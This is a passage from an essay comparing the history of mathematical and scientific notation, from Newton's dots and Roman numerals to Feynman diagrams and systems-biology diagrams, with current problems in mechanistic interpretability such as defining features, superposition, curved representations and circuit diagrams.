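The dots may still have become more of a burden as the problems changed. From the 1740s, Continental mathematicians increasingly studied quantities that depend on several variables, which dots don't represent well. But British and Continental mathematicians also wanted different things from symbols. Newton came to regard algebra as a way of finding results and geometry as the way to prove them. On Gray's account, British mathematicians wanted to interpret their steps as they went along, while those on the Continent wanted to manipulate symbols mechanically. Gray attributes Leonhard Euler's success in rewriting mechanics in the language of calculus to the concept of a function, which neither Newton nor Leibniz had. Euler also introduced the notation f(x), so here too the concept and its notation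 arrived together.

The same review describes an older restriction that seems to have mattered more than dots. Christiaan Huygens, a generation older than Newton, wrote mathematics in the ancient language of proportions. Its rules allowed comparisons of distances with distances, but not of distances with times. A mathematician could not write that the distance a body falls is proportional to the square of the time, only that two distances are to each other as the squares of two times:

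```
s1 : s2 :: t1² : t2²
```

Newton wrote equations directly between different kinds of quantity, which made the new physics possible and greatly troubled Huygens. The obstacle had been a rule that such equations made no sense, and new symbols would not have helped unless mathematicians also gave up that rule.

### Multiplying with Roman numerals

Roman numerals have an even worse reputation than Newton's dots. In *On notation*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra calls them the prime example of a notation that makes manipulation clumsy. They are easy to add, but multiplying them looks harder.

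Schlimm and the psychologist Hansjörg Neth examined this in *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices* (2008), for which they simulated step-by-step procedures for both kinds of numeral. To multiply Roman numerals, a person can multiply each symbol in one numeral by each symbol in the other, collect the results and trade them for larger symbols. For 56 times 72:

```
LVI × LXXII

        L      X     X     I     I
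  L    MMD     D     D     L     L
  V    CCL     L     L     V     V
  I    L       X     X     I     I

collect:   MM DDD CC LLLLLL XX VV II
trade:     MMMM XXX II
```

The result is 4,032. In modern numerals the same calculation needs only 6 × 2, 5 × 2, 6 × 7 and 5 × 7, which give 112 and 3,920, and then an addition. A simple count shows what each system demands:

| | Modern | Roman |
|---|---|---|
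| Products to look up | 4 | 15 |
| Symbols written before adding or trading | 7 | 19 |
| Digits carried | 3 | 0 |
| Facts to memorise for multiplication in general | 81 | 27 |

The 81 facts are 36 products and 45 sums of single digits. The 27 are 21 products of Roman symbols and six trades, such as two Vs for an X. (These figures leave out multiplication by 0 or 1 and count 6 × 7 and 7 × 6 as one fact.)

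Schlimm and Neth's simulations showed the same trade-off. Roman numerals put less strain on memory but require many more steps on paper because they are longer. Modern numerals also work better for large numbers, since ten digits are enough to write any of them, whereas Roman numerals need new symbols or very long rows of old ones.

None of this supports the common claim that mathematics could advance only after Europe dropped Roman numerals. Schlimm calls the role such claims give to notation speculative, and notes that people in Mesopotamia used a place-value system before Roman numerals existed. Critics of Roman numerals often focus on the missing symbol for zero without asking what zero does in a given calculation.

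### When a change of symbols did open something up

Schlimm's warning about Descartes, that the great advance was a mapping between geometry and algebra, concerns coordinates. The history of exponents gives notation a larger role. Early algebraists had a separate name for each power of an unknown number:

| Writer | x | x² | x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xylander, 1575 | N | Q | C |
| Vieta, 1591 | A | Aq | Ac |
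| Harriot, 1631 | a | aa | aaa |
| Hérigone, 1634 | a | a2 | a3 |
| Descartes, 1637 | x | xx | x³ |

Q and C stand for the Latin words for square and cube, but the letters don't help a reader work out Q times C. Once mathematicians label powers with numbers, they can add the labels, as in x² · x³ = x⁵, and state a rule that covers every case.

Mathematicians who write powers as numbers can also ask what other numbers would mean in the same place. Simon Stevin, who wrote the power as a number in a circle, used 0 for terms without the unknown and ½ for a square root. Using ½ makes sense because x^½ · x^½ should be x¹. A mathematician who wrote N, Q and C for the unknown, its square and its cube had no similar reason to look for a power between "none" and N. This is one of the clearest historical cases of a notation leading people to a concept, though someone still had to notice that the rule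 for adding exponents could guide the extension to new numbers.

### Gauss against Dijkstra

In the eighteenth century Edward Waring published a theorem without a proof, crediting it to John Wilson. The theorem is that if n is a prime number, then 1 · 2 · 3 · … · (n − 1) + 1 is divisible by n. For n = 5, the sum is 25, which is divisible by 5. Waring thought such theorems would be especially hard to prove because "no notation can be imagined by which to express a prime number" (translated by Lienert, 2023, in *Lagrange's Proof of Wilson's Theorem*).

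Lagrange soon proved it without any such notation. The proof begins by multiplying out a product, which for n = 5 is:

```
(x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 3)(x + 4) = x⁴ + 10x³ + 35x² + 50x + 24
```

The last number, 24, is 1 · 2 · 3 · 4. Lagrange replaced x with x + 1 and compared the two versions to derive equations that connect the numbers on the right. One of these equations is 4 · 24 = 1 + 10 + 35 + 50. The equations also imply that 10, 35 and 50 are divisible by 5. Rearranging gives 24 + 1 = 5 · 24 − (10 + 35 + 50), so 24 + 1 must be divisible by 5 too. The same argument works for every prime n. It uses the fact that n is prime only to show that smaller numbers in the denominators of certain fractions cannot cancel a factor of n.

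In the *Disquisitiones Arithmeticae* (1801), Gauss responded to Waring's remark on Wilson's theorem by writing that truths of this kind should come from notions rather than notations. His own proof relies on one simple notion. When n is prime, each number from 2 to n − 2 has a partner in that range such that their product leaves a remainder of 1 on division by n.

But the same book introduced a new notation, in which a ≡ b (mod 17) means that a and b differ by a multiple of 17. Lienert invites students to check the theorem for n = 17 with and without it. Without it, they face a 14-digit number. With it, they can pair off the factors from 2 to 15:

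```
2·9 ≡ 3·6 ≡ 4·13 ≡ 5·7 ≡ 8·15 ≡ 10·12 ≡ 11·14 ≡ 1   (mod 17)
```

Only 1 and 16 remain, and 16 ≡ −1, so the whole product is ≡ −1 and adding 1 makes it a multiple of 17. The proof depends on the idea of partners, while the notation lets the reader see in one line that the proof works.

Dijkstra disagreed with Gauss. *On notation* argues that the right notation often makes all the difference, "notwithstanding Gauss even between feasibility and nonfeasibility". In *The notational conventions I adopted, and why*, Dijkstra wanted to "let the symbols do the work", which means transforming formulas by explicit rules while temporarily ignoring their meaning. This requires an unambiguous, operative notation.

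Dijkstra's examples are mostly of notations that get in the way. One concerns Boole's algebra as engineers write it for switches, in which two laws look like this:

```
P(Q + R) = PQ + PR
P + QR   = (P + Q)(P + R)
```

Both are true of switches, but only the upper one is true of ordinary numbers. For that reason, Dijkstra expected many engineers to be unsure of the lower one. Borrowing the symbols of arithmetic made Boole's algebra easy to learn but its symmetry harder to see.

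Another example is De Morgan's notation, which negated a letter by changing its case and so had no direct way to negate a compound expression such as "P or Q". Yet De Morgan is famous for the law that "not (P or Q)" is the same as "(not P) and (not Q)". Dijkstra joked that the law would probably not have made De Morgan immortal if his notation had been better. The example also supports Gauss's side, since De Morgan stated the law in a notation that could barely express it.

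Gauss and Dijkstra were thinking of different kinds of problems. A short proof may depend on one good idea that a mathematician could explain in words, while a long derivation depends on many small steps, and a clumsy notation makes each of them slower and more error-prone. Calculating the electron's magnetic moment with thousands of Feynman diagrams is the kind of problem Dijkstra had in mind. Nobody yet knows whether neural network researchers are missing an idea like Gauss's partners or a notation like the sign ≡.

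### The notations people forgot

All these comparisons, like Zhang and colleagues' survey, are weakened by covering only notations that somebody thought worth remembering. Cajori's history of mathematical notation, which Dijkstra thought "a graveyard of notations" described well, gives some idea of how many fell out of use. Schlimm quotes its counts of at least 27 varieties of symbols for roots in use at the end of the sixteenth century, about 34 notations for decimal fractions and half a dozen alternatives to the equals sign. Leibniz alone used several pairs of signs for "greater than" and "less than".

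Most of these were competing ways to write one idea, so mathematics lost little when they disappeared. Mathematicians have not always needed to settle on one notation, either. They never reached a true consensus on how to write derivatives, and many versions still coexist, according to an MAA article on the history of calculus notation. If the choice between them mattered greatly, we might expect stronger pressure to settle it.

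Some forgotten notations had real advantages. Frege built logic from only "not" and "if … then", so that apart from substitution a single rule of inference was enough: from A and "if A then B", conclude B. Frege wrote the condition on a lower branch:

```
if A then B              if A then (if B then C)

---+--- B                ---+---+--- C
   |                        |   |
   +--- A                   |   +--- B
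                            |
                            +------- A
```

Applying the rule removes the lowest branch, so if A is true, the drawing on the right becomes "if B then C". Schlimm points out that the main connective in Frege's script is always the one furthest to the left, whereas in a modern formula it can be anywhere and the reader has to find it. Despite these merits, logicians abandoned the script. They kept Frege's logical ideas but wrote them in symbols that come largely from Giuseppe Peano and Bertrand Russell, so the ideas did not need that particular notation.

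### Could a biologist fix a radio?

In the late twentieth century, biologists learned a great deal about the molecules that control living cells. Many of them studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, because its failure can contribute to cancer. By 2002 they were publishing about 10,000 papers on it a year. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, complained that the models kept proving wrong, the hoped-for drugs mostly failed, and biologists seemed to understand less as they learned more facts.

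Lazebnik, who worked on apoptosis, suspected that something was wrong with the whole approach, so he imagined applying it to something people already understand, a broken transistor radio. The radio has about a hundred parts, roughly as many as a fairly complex cell signalling pathway has molecules. He asked how biologists would find the fault if they knew only that the box was supposed to play music.

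They would buy many identical working radios, open them, classify the parts by colour and shape, and then remove parts one by one. One researcher would find that removing a certain wire stops the music, and then discover that the wire connects a long metal object to the rest of the radio. They would call this object, the aerial for one kind of reception, the Most Important Component. Another researcher would find a graphite object that some radios need instead, and call it the Really Important Component. The two camps would argue until someone discovered the switch that selects between the two components.

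The biologists would eventually have a full catalogue of the radio's parts, how they connect, and what happens when each is removed. With it they could repair a radio with one visibly burnt-out part. They would probably fail if several adjustable parts were out of tune, because those parts would look normal and have all their connections.

Yet an engineer or a trained repairman could almost certainly fix the radio. Lazebnik attributes the difference to language. Engineers draw circuits by fixed rules, so any engineer can read the drawing and recognise familiar modules, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never seen. The drawing also gives the quantities that matter, such as the resistance of each resistor, and leaves out colour and shape. Biologists typically draw a favourite protein in the middle and connect it to everything else with arrows.

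A very small circuit shows what the numbers add:

```
9 V ---[ 1000 ohms ]---+---[ 2000 ohms ]--- 0 V
                       |
                    output
```

The output voltage is 9 × 2000/(1000 + 2000) = 6 volts. If an engineer measures 9 volts, the right-hand resistor has probably come loose. If the reading is 0, the left-hand resistor has probably come loose. A reading of 4.5 volts would suggest that a resistance has changed, even though both parts look normal. Removing parts one at a time would only show that the left-hand resistor "activates" the output and the right-hand one "inhibits" it, which is true but not enough to predict the 6 volts or explain a reading of 4.5.

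Lazebnik anticipated several objections. Some biologists thought cells were too complex for an engineer's approach. Lazebnik replied that a method that fails on a radio is unlikely to do better on something more complicated, and that a radio also looks hopelessly complex to someone who cannot read its diagram. Others thought biologists knew too little to begin. Lazebnik argued that a formal description helps them see what to measure. When biochemists found that a measured reaction rate differed from the calculated one, for example, the gap could lead them to an unknown enzyme.

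The second reply is stronger than the first. Even if removing parts is a poor way to understand a radio, an engineer's language may not work for cells. Engineers also have laws that relate voltage to current, and they chose the radio's parts so that these laws would predict the behaviour of the whole. A circuit diagram is useful because of this knowledge. Fluency in a notation also does not help much without the right description of the particular object. Lazebnik's own radio stayed broken partly because its circuit diagram was lost.

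### What happened when biologists got a standard notation

Researchers published the Systems Biology Graphical Notation (SBGN) in 2009. It gives fixed meanings to symbols for molecules and to the lines between them. In an informal diagram, an arrow from the protein Raf to the protein MEK could mean that Raf changes MEK, binds to it or causes the cell to make more of it. In SBGN's most detailed language, the drawing looks roughly like this:

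```
[ MEK ] -----[ ]-----> [ MEK with phosphate ]
              o
              |
           [ Raf ]
```

The small box represents a process that turns one form of MEK into another, and the line ending in a circle means that Raf speeds up the process without being used up. *Exploring the evolution of biochemical models at the network level* explains that SBGN has three languages. The one shown here describes mechanisms. Another lists the relationships an entity can have, without regard to time, and the third shows only which activities influence which.

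By 2015, according to *Metabolomics, Standards, and Metabolic Modeling for Synthetic Biology in Plants*, at least five databases offered maps in SBGN, including Reactome, a large collection of biological pathways. More than 20 software tools supported the notation. A common file format lets these tools exchange maps. Each symbol corresponds to an entry in a standard vocabulary, so a program can identify what kind of process it represents.

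Laboratory biologists seem to have changed their habits much less. In 2016, seven years after the standard appeared, *Modelling the Structure and Dynamics of Biological Pathways* still described most pathway diagrams as ad hoc drawings that nobody could directly compare or combine, and proposed its own graphical language. Touré, Le Novère and colleagues (2018), in *Quick tips for creating effective and impactful biological pathways*, observed that readers of published maps relied on lengthy legends or, more often, on their own interpretation. In 2020 the specification of SBGN's file format, *Systems biology graphical notation markup language (SBGNML) version 0.3*, still expressed hope of increasing adoption. These are impressions from people who promote formal notations, not counts of published figures, but they agree with one another.

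One plausible reason is that an author has to learn the symbols and decide exactly what every arrow means, while the benefits go mainly to readers, database curators and programmers. An author may also not know enough to be exact. Someone who has found only that Raf increases the activity of MEK cannot honestly draw the mechanism, and has to use SBGN's less detailed language for activities. An informal arrow lets the author avoid showing this gap in knowledge, to the reader's disadvantage.

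SBGN only partly tests Lazebnik's argument. Lazebnik wanted a language that was both standard and quantitative, and had already criticised earlier proposals for lacking numbers. An SBGN map shows which processes take place but not how fast. Modellers describe the speeds with equations and separate file formats, such as the Systems Biology Markup Language, and some programs can display those models as SBGN maps. On the five tests, SBGN does well at giving each expression one meaning, but people do most of the calculating with other tools. Its supporters mainly promise better storage, display and exchange of knowledge, which are useful but fall well short of the miracle drugs that Lazebnik hoped a formal approach might bring.

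### A microprocessor with a known design

Fifteen years after Lazebnik's essay, the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording carried out a real version of the radio test. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and games consoles. Enthusiasts had already reconstructed the chip's wiring from photographs, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 of its transistors, the switches that do the computing. They chose three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

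In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors were needed by only one game. They belong to simple circuits that, for example, add binary numbers, and one game happened to depend on a circuit that the others could do without. No part of the chip is specific to *Donkey Kong*, but a neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might conclude that these were the *Donkey Kong* transistors.

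Other methods had similar problems. The activity of some transistors was strongly related to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although their function had no direct connection with brightness. A statistical method that looks for patterns across many transistors did find signals related to the chip's clock and to reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed interesting structure but did not explain how the chip processes information.

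The methods failed to find how the transistors were grouped: which transistors form a gate that computes "and" or "or", which gates form an adder, and how the adder serves the program. Lack of data didn't cause this failure, since the researchers had the complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor as often as they liked. Interpretability researchers can do the same with a neural network, but neuroscientists can't with a brain. The researchers also had a notation, because engineers had been describing such circuits with Boolean algebra since Shannon.

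The comparison with brains is limited because a single fault is more likely to stop a digital chip than a brain, and starting a video game is a crude behaviour to test. A chip should also be easier to understand in one respect. Its designers built it from standard parts, such as gates and adders, so an engineer studying the wiring of an unfamiliar chip knows to look for them. Nobody put standard parts into a trained neural network, so researchers have to discover its parts before they can give them symbols.

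## What can researchers not yet state about a network's insides?

Physicists usually start with observations and look for equations that fit them. People who study neural networks have the equations from the start. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this as a reversal of the usual order of science, because researchers run experiments to understand a formal object that they can already write down in full. (Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that looks for the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour.)

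To say what is missing, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels of description that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for machines that process information. Applied to the induction head, they look like this:

| Level | Induction head |
|---|---|
| Computational: what is the goal? | Continue a sequence that has occurred before |
| Algorithmic: what are the steps? | Record at each position which token came before it, find the record that matches the current token, copy the token at that position |
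| Implementation: what carries out the steps? | Multiplication by particular weight matrices |

Researchers know essentially everything about the implementation level. For most of what a large language model does, they know little about the algorithmic level.

Mathematicians have recently had a similar argument about proofs. After AI systems solved several famous problems, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists objected in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but replied that what counts as understanding has changed before, for example when symbolic calculation joined geometric construction. Both sides accept that people can have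 a correct proof before they understand it. But even a proof that nobody understands is about objects that mathematicians have defined, whereas interpretability researchers have no agreed definition of the parts they are looking for.

### What is a feature?

The usual term for such a part is "feature". In 2022 the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, called it surprisingly hard to define and considered several candidates:

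| A feature is … | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| a property of the input that people can put into words and that the network encodes as a direction | Excludes features that people don't understand |
| any function of the input | Counts every mixture of features as a feature |
| one of the independent units into which the network's activations can be divided | Leaves "independent" vague |
| whatever the network would give its own neuron if it had enough neurons | Depends on what a larger, imaginary network would do |

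A neuron is the same thing as a unit. A direction is a fixed list of numbers, one per neuron. A network encodes a property as a direction if it adds a multiple of that list to its activations when the property is present. Olah objected to the second definition because a "car detector" seems importantly different from a "car and cat detector", which looks like an arbitrary mixture. He preferred the third definition, although it was fuzzier than the first.

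Later work has not settled what counts as a feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says researchers use the term for neurons, directions and parts of circuits, among other things. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) applies it to any component that represents a model's internals in a way people can understand, which has the same difficulty as Olah's first definition.

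The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects it. This definition is more careful, because researchers can test both conditions with interventions. But the survey defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information", which people need not be able to describe. "Car or cat" could count as such a unit, since it applies to many pictures, and a direction that combines the car and cat directions could both predict it and affect the network's output. To exclude it, researchers would have to explain "distinct", which is about as hard as explaining "independent".

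Even the induction head raises this problem. The activations at B's position contain a record that the previous token was A. If a feature is a direction, the network may need a separate feature for every token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands. But "previous token" may be a single feature with that many possible values if a feature can be a larger geometric structure. Two researchers could agree about every weight in the network and still count its features differently.

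### Overlapping features

Even if researchers agreed that features are directions, superposition (more features than dimensions) would make them hard to find. The smallest example has three features and two neurons. Give each feature a direction of length 1 and space the directions 120 degrees apart:

```
v1 = ( 1,     0   )
v2 = (-0.5,   0.87)
v3 = (-0.5,  -0.87)
```

The inner product of the activations with a feature's direction gives a reading of how strongly that feature is present. If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). The reading for the first feature is 1, as it should be, but the reading for the second is 1 × (-0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = -0.5, and the reading for the third is also -0.5. With only two features, the network could have put their directions at right angles, and either feature alone would have given a reading of 0 for the other.

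| Features present | Activations | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first | (1, 0) | 1 | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | -1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the interference does little harm because a later unit can apply max(0, z), which turns -0.5 into 0 and leaves 1 unchanged. When two features are present, both of their readings fall to half the correct value. When all three are present, the directions cancel and the activations are the same as when no feature is present. The arrangement therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

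Both neurons here respond to more than one feature. The first responds to all three, and the second is positive for one and negative for another. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic, and they find many of them in real networks. Finding them is consistent with superposition but does not prove it. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every feature, and they treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

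The usual way to separate overlapping features is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns a long list of directions and tries to rebuild each set of activations from a few of them. Its training penalises two things:

```
(error in the rebuilt activations)² + λ × (sum of the strengths used)
```

In the example, the first direction at strength 1 rebuilds (1, 0) exactly, and so do the three directions at strengths 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the single direction. The activations fit both descriptions equally well, so the researcher chooses between them by assuming that features are sparse.

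*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses "feature" to mean a unit of a sparse autoencoder. This definition is exact, but it makes features depend on the autoencoder's training. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research in which autoencoders trained on general text usually had no good unit for refusing a harmful request, whereas those trained on chat conversations did.

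### Features that lie on curves

Some properties do not fit on one direction at all. Suppose that a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1. Along the direction that points to Monday, the readings are:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | -0.22 | -0.90 | -0.90 | -0.22 | 0.62 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along this direction. Adding a second direction at right angles to it separates them, but neither direction then represents anything as simple as a day. The natural description is the circle, on which moving one day later is a rotation by a seventh of a turn.

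In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements of this kind for days, colours, ages and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. Moving the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions gradually too, so the curve seems to affect what the model does.

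*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) works out a more detailed case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict where each line ends, although it sees tokens rather than letters. In one test, the limit was 50 characters and the line already had 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so "aluminum" had to go on the next line.

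The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A straight line had seemed a good description at first, because a weighted sum of the activations predicted the count very accurately (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect). When the researchers replaced only the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for a different count, they changed whether the model ended the line of text.

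A close relative of a sparse autoencoder, trained on the same model, described the curve with ten features. One was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters, another at 45 to 65, and so on, with about two active at a time. Together they reproduced the curve well, apart from slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing.

The curve makes the next step easier to follow. Certain attention heads compute how much room is left by rotating the curve for the current count against a similar curve for the line width. Query and key then match when the difference between the two numbers falls in a particular range. Someone using separate features would instead have to describe many pairwise connections, and there could be a hundred if the line width also had ten features. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra work a "complexity tax". However,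 the curve is harder to find than separate features because a researcher has to guess which quantity varies along it. This is feasible for a character count, but much harder for something like tone or intention.

Bhalla and colleagues have proposed a formal version of the idea:

```
activations = f1(m1) + f2(m2) + ...      with only a few terms present
```

Each m is a position, such as "Wednesday", on a curve or curved surface, and each f maps that position to a point in the space of activations. If every curve is a straight ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the older picture of features as directions. The researchers do not claim that real networks satisfy the formula. In a footnote, they call their use of "manifold", the mathematical term for such curves and surfaces, "partly convention" and "partly hope".

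They also use the formula to explain some failures of sparse autoencoders. Two training runs can divide the same curve at different places and so produce different features. Changing one feature can also push the activations off the curve. On the circle of weekdays, for example, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is near the centre, where there is no day. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) cites evidence that moving activations off such a surface can ruin a language model's fluency.

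Adding curves may still be too simple. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied how language models represent a probability distribution and found that the surface for the distribution's mean and spread was not simply the sum of a curve for each. Other researchers prefer different units. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) gives every feature a subspace that may have several dimensions, and *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the space of activations into local regions, each with its own directions of variation.

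### How much is left unexplained?

One could describe the small "exclusive or" network from earlier by saying that its output is the number of inputs that are 1. This description leaves out the second hidden unit. It is right for three of the four possible input pairs, which makes it 75% accurate. But when both inputs are 1, it gives 2 instead of 0, so its average squared error is 1, four times the error from always answering 0.5. Whether the description is fairly good or terrible depends on the measure.

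For large networks, researchers often put an autoencoder's rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million units, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. That figure measures only how much the part the autoencoder failed to rebuild matters for predicting text on average, not what share of GPT-4 the autoencoder explained. A small missing part could still be crucial in a rare, dangerous situation.

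Some diagrams include an "error node" that holds whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. This keeps the arithmetic correct, but Sharkey and colleagues describe the node's contents as "everything else". They also cite evidence that a linear formula can predict much of the error from the original activations. The autoencoder is therefore probably missing something systematic.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that researchers can interpret a network only to a chosen precision, using a chosen measure of precision. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly may accept an error too large for a safety guarantee. This seems right, and it means that "we understand 80% of this network" has no standard meaning. Researchers also lack a standard test of whether two explanations are equivalent.

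### Missing concepts

One explanation for these gaps is that the field still lacks the right concepts. Sharkey and colleagues come closest to this view. They write that there is still no satisfying definition of a feature, and that researchers need more conceptual clarity than the idea of superposition provides. They hope that theories of why networks perform well on new inputs will help, but none has yet given interpretability researchers an object they can easily use.

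The history of the one-dimensional feature supports them. Researchers at first assumed in their definition of linear representation that features were one-dimensional, and later findings refuted that assumption. But mathematicians had studied curves for centuries before Gurnee and colleagues connected them to a particular part of a network, much as Shannon connected Boole's algebra to relays. The missing concepts may already exist in another subject.

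If researchers lack adequate concepts, new symbols alone will not solve the problem. A notation can suggest a concept when its rules leave an obvious gap, as when writing powers as numbers led Stevin to use ½ for a square root. But those rules already worked for whole numbers, and nobody has comparably reliable rules for combining features. Sharkey and colleagues note that even confused concepts can be useful in practice, so researchers can keep working before they have better ones.

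### Loose use of words

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) complain that "mechanistic interpretability" has four meanings: research into causal mechanisms, any study of a network's internals, the work of one particular community, and the whole field. A stricter causal definition requires a complete path from input to output. The usual account of induction heads would not meet this definition, because it does not explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

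The word "feature" is similarly ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that it sometimes means something inside the network, such as a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle of a representation and call what it represents the content.

A small change of notation would help here. For the induction head, one could write *prev = A* for the fact that the previous token was A, and *v_A* for the direction that is supposed to record it. The sentence "the feature is present at this position" could mean either that the previous token was A or that the activations here contain *v_A*. Using two symbols would show which is meant, and would make "*v_A* records *prev = A*" a separate claim that an intervention could refute. Some researchers already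 call the units of a sparse autoencoder "latents" for the same reason.

Some of the disagreement is about more than terminology. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* attributes the many uses of "feature" to a real dispute about the right level of analysis. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single right level, and think that different ways of dividing a network suit different purposes. With clearer symbols, two researchers could see where they disagree, but not who is right. And if biologists' experience with SBGN is a guide, many authors will not use them.

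### Enough mathematics, too few experiments

Barez and colleagues lean toward the view that researchers have the mathematics they need but haven't done enough work with it. They admit that explanations are often incomplete, that current methods scale poorly, and that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. They call these problems "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". For example, most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token, whereas a harmful plan may take thousands. But they want better units of representation too, so they do not think more experiments would be enough.

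The character-counting study is good evidence for this view. Gurnee and colleagues used averages, rotations and inner products, which were all standard long before language models. They mainly needed time and a good guess about what to measure. The microprocessor study is evidence against it, because Jonas and Kording could record anything they liked and still failed to find the chip's adders, so more experiments help only if they are the right ones.

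On this view, a new notation would be useful mainly for bookkeeping. Feynman diagrams helped physicists make sure they had included every term, and a good notation for networks might likewise help researchers keep track of thousands of features and the connections between them. It could save researchers a lot of work, but they could still be unable to say what a feature is.

### No short description

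The most pessimistic possibility is that much of what a network does has no short description. This is worth taking seriously because, in any fixed language, there are too few short descriptions to cover most strings of binary digits. Fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length has a description at least ten digits shorter. Changing the notation changes which strings have short descriptions, but no notation can give short descriptions to most strings.

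Trained networks differ from random strings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities, which make a short description possible. But they also accept that networks sometimes memorise answers. The rule for continuing A B … A with B fits in a sentence, while a thousand memorised birthdays probably can't be described that briefly in any notation.

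Olah writes that people often want a short explanation of a neural network but should expect understanding one to be at least as hard as working out how a large, complicated program works from its machine code. Programmers sometimes manage this, and the resulting explanation is long but understandable in parts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider "alien concepts", which a network uses but people could never understand, even with good explanations and new words for them. They call the assumption that such concepts are rare or unimportant the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its weak form, it holds that people can understand most of a network's important behaviour. They regard this as necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, but they do not argue that it is true, and they leave its exact formulation to future work.

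If the description of a network is long but understandable, notation still matters a lot, because good organisation might let a safety researcher find the few pages about deception without reading the rest. If the concepts are alien to people, a notation might still let them calculate what the network will do by following rules, but they could not grasp what the symbols mean.

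## What does a circuit diagram of a network say, and what does it leave out?

Interpretability researchers usually present a mechanism as a circuit, a box-and-arrow drawing of the part of a network's computation that they think produces some behaviour. These drawings have looked much the same since 2020, but the meaning of the boxes and arrows has changed several times, as has the range of inputs one drawing covers.

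### What the arrows have meant

The first circuits of this kind came from networks that recognise pictures. Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) drew each feature as a node and the weight between two features as an arrow. A positive number on the arrow from "wheel" to "car" meant that the network multiplies its wheel activation by that number and adds the result when it computes its car activation. Weights don't change after training, so the same arrow applied to every picture.

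Language models are harder to draw like this, because attention heads move information between positions in shares that depend on the text. Elhage and colleagues (2021) separated what depends on the text from what doesn't. If x_t stands for the activations at position t, a head does two things:

```
score(t, s) = x_t · (A x_s)                          where to read from
output(t)   = sum over s of share(t, s) × (B x_s)    what to copy
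```

The matrix A combines the head's query and key matrices, and B combines its value and output matrices. With the shares fixed, the second line contains only multiplication and addition, so an arrow from one head to a later one is a product of matrices. In a model with two attention layers and nothing else, this was enough to explain induction heads. The earlier head's B writes a record of the previous token, and the later head's A compares the current token with that record.

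Wang and colleagues (2022) used whole attention heads as nodes in their study of how GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In their circuit of 26 heads, some detect that John occurs twice, others steer attention away from John, and others copy the remaining name. An arrow means that, in experiments on this one family of sentences, replacing what one head passes to another changed the answer. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) later traced redundant paths for the same behaviour, which earlier studies had not shown.

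By the time of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, researchers were using "circuit" for almost any part of a network drawn with scores on its arrows. Their own drawings, called attribution graphs, are more detailed than Wang's but cover much less text:

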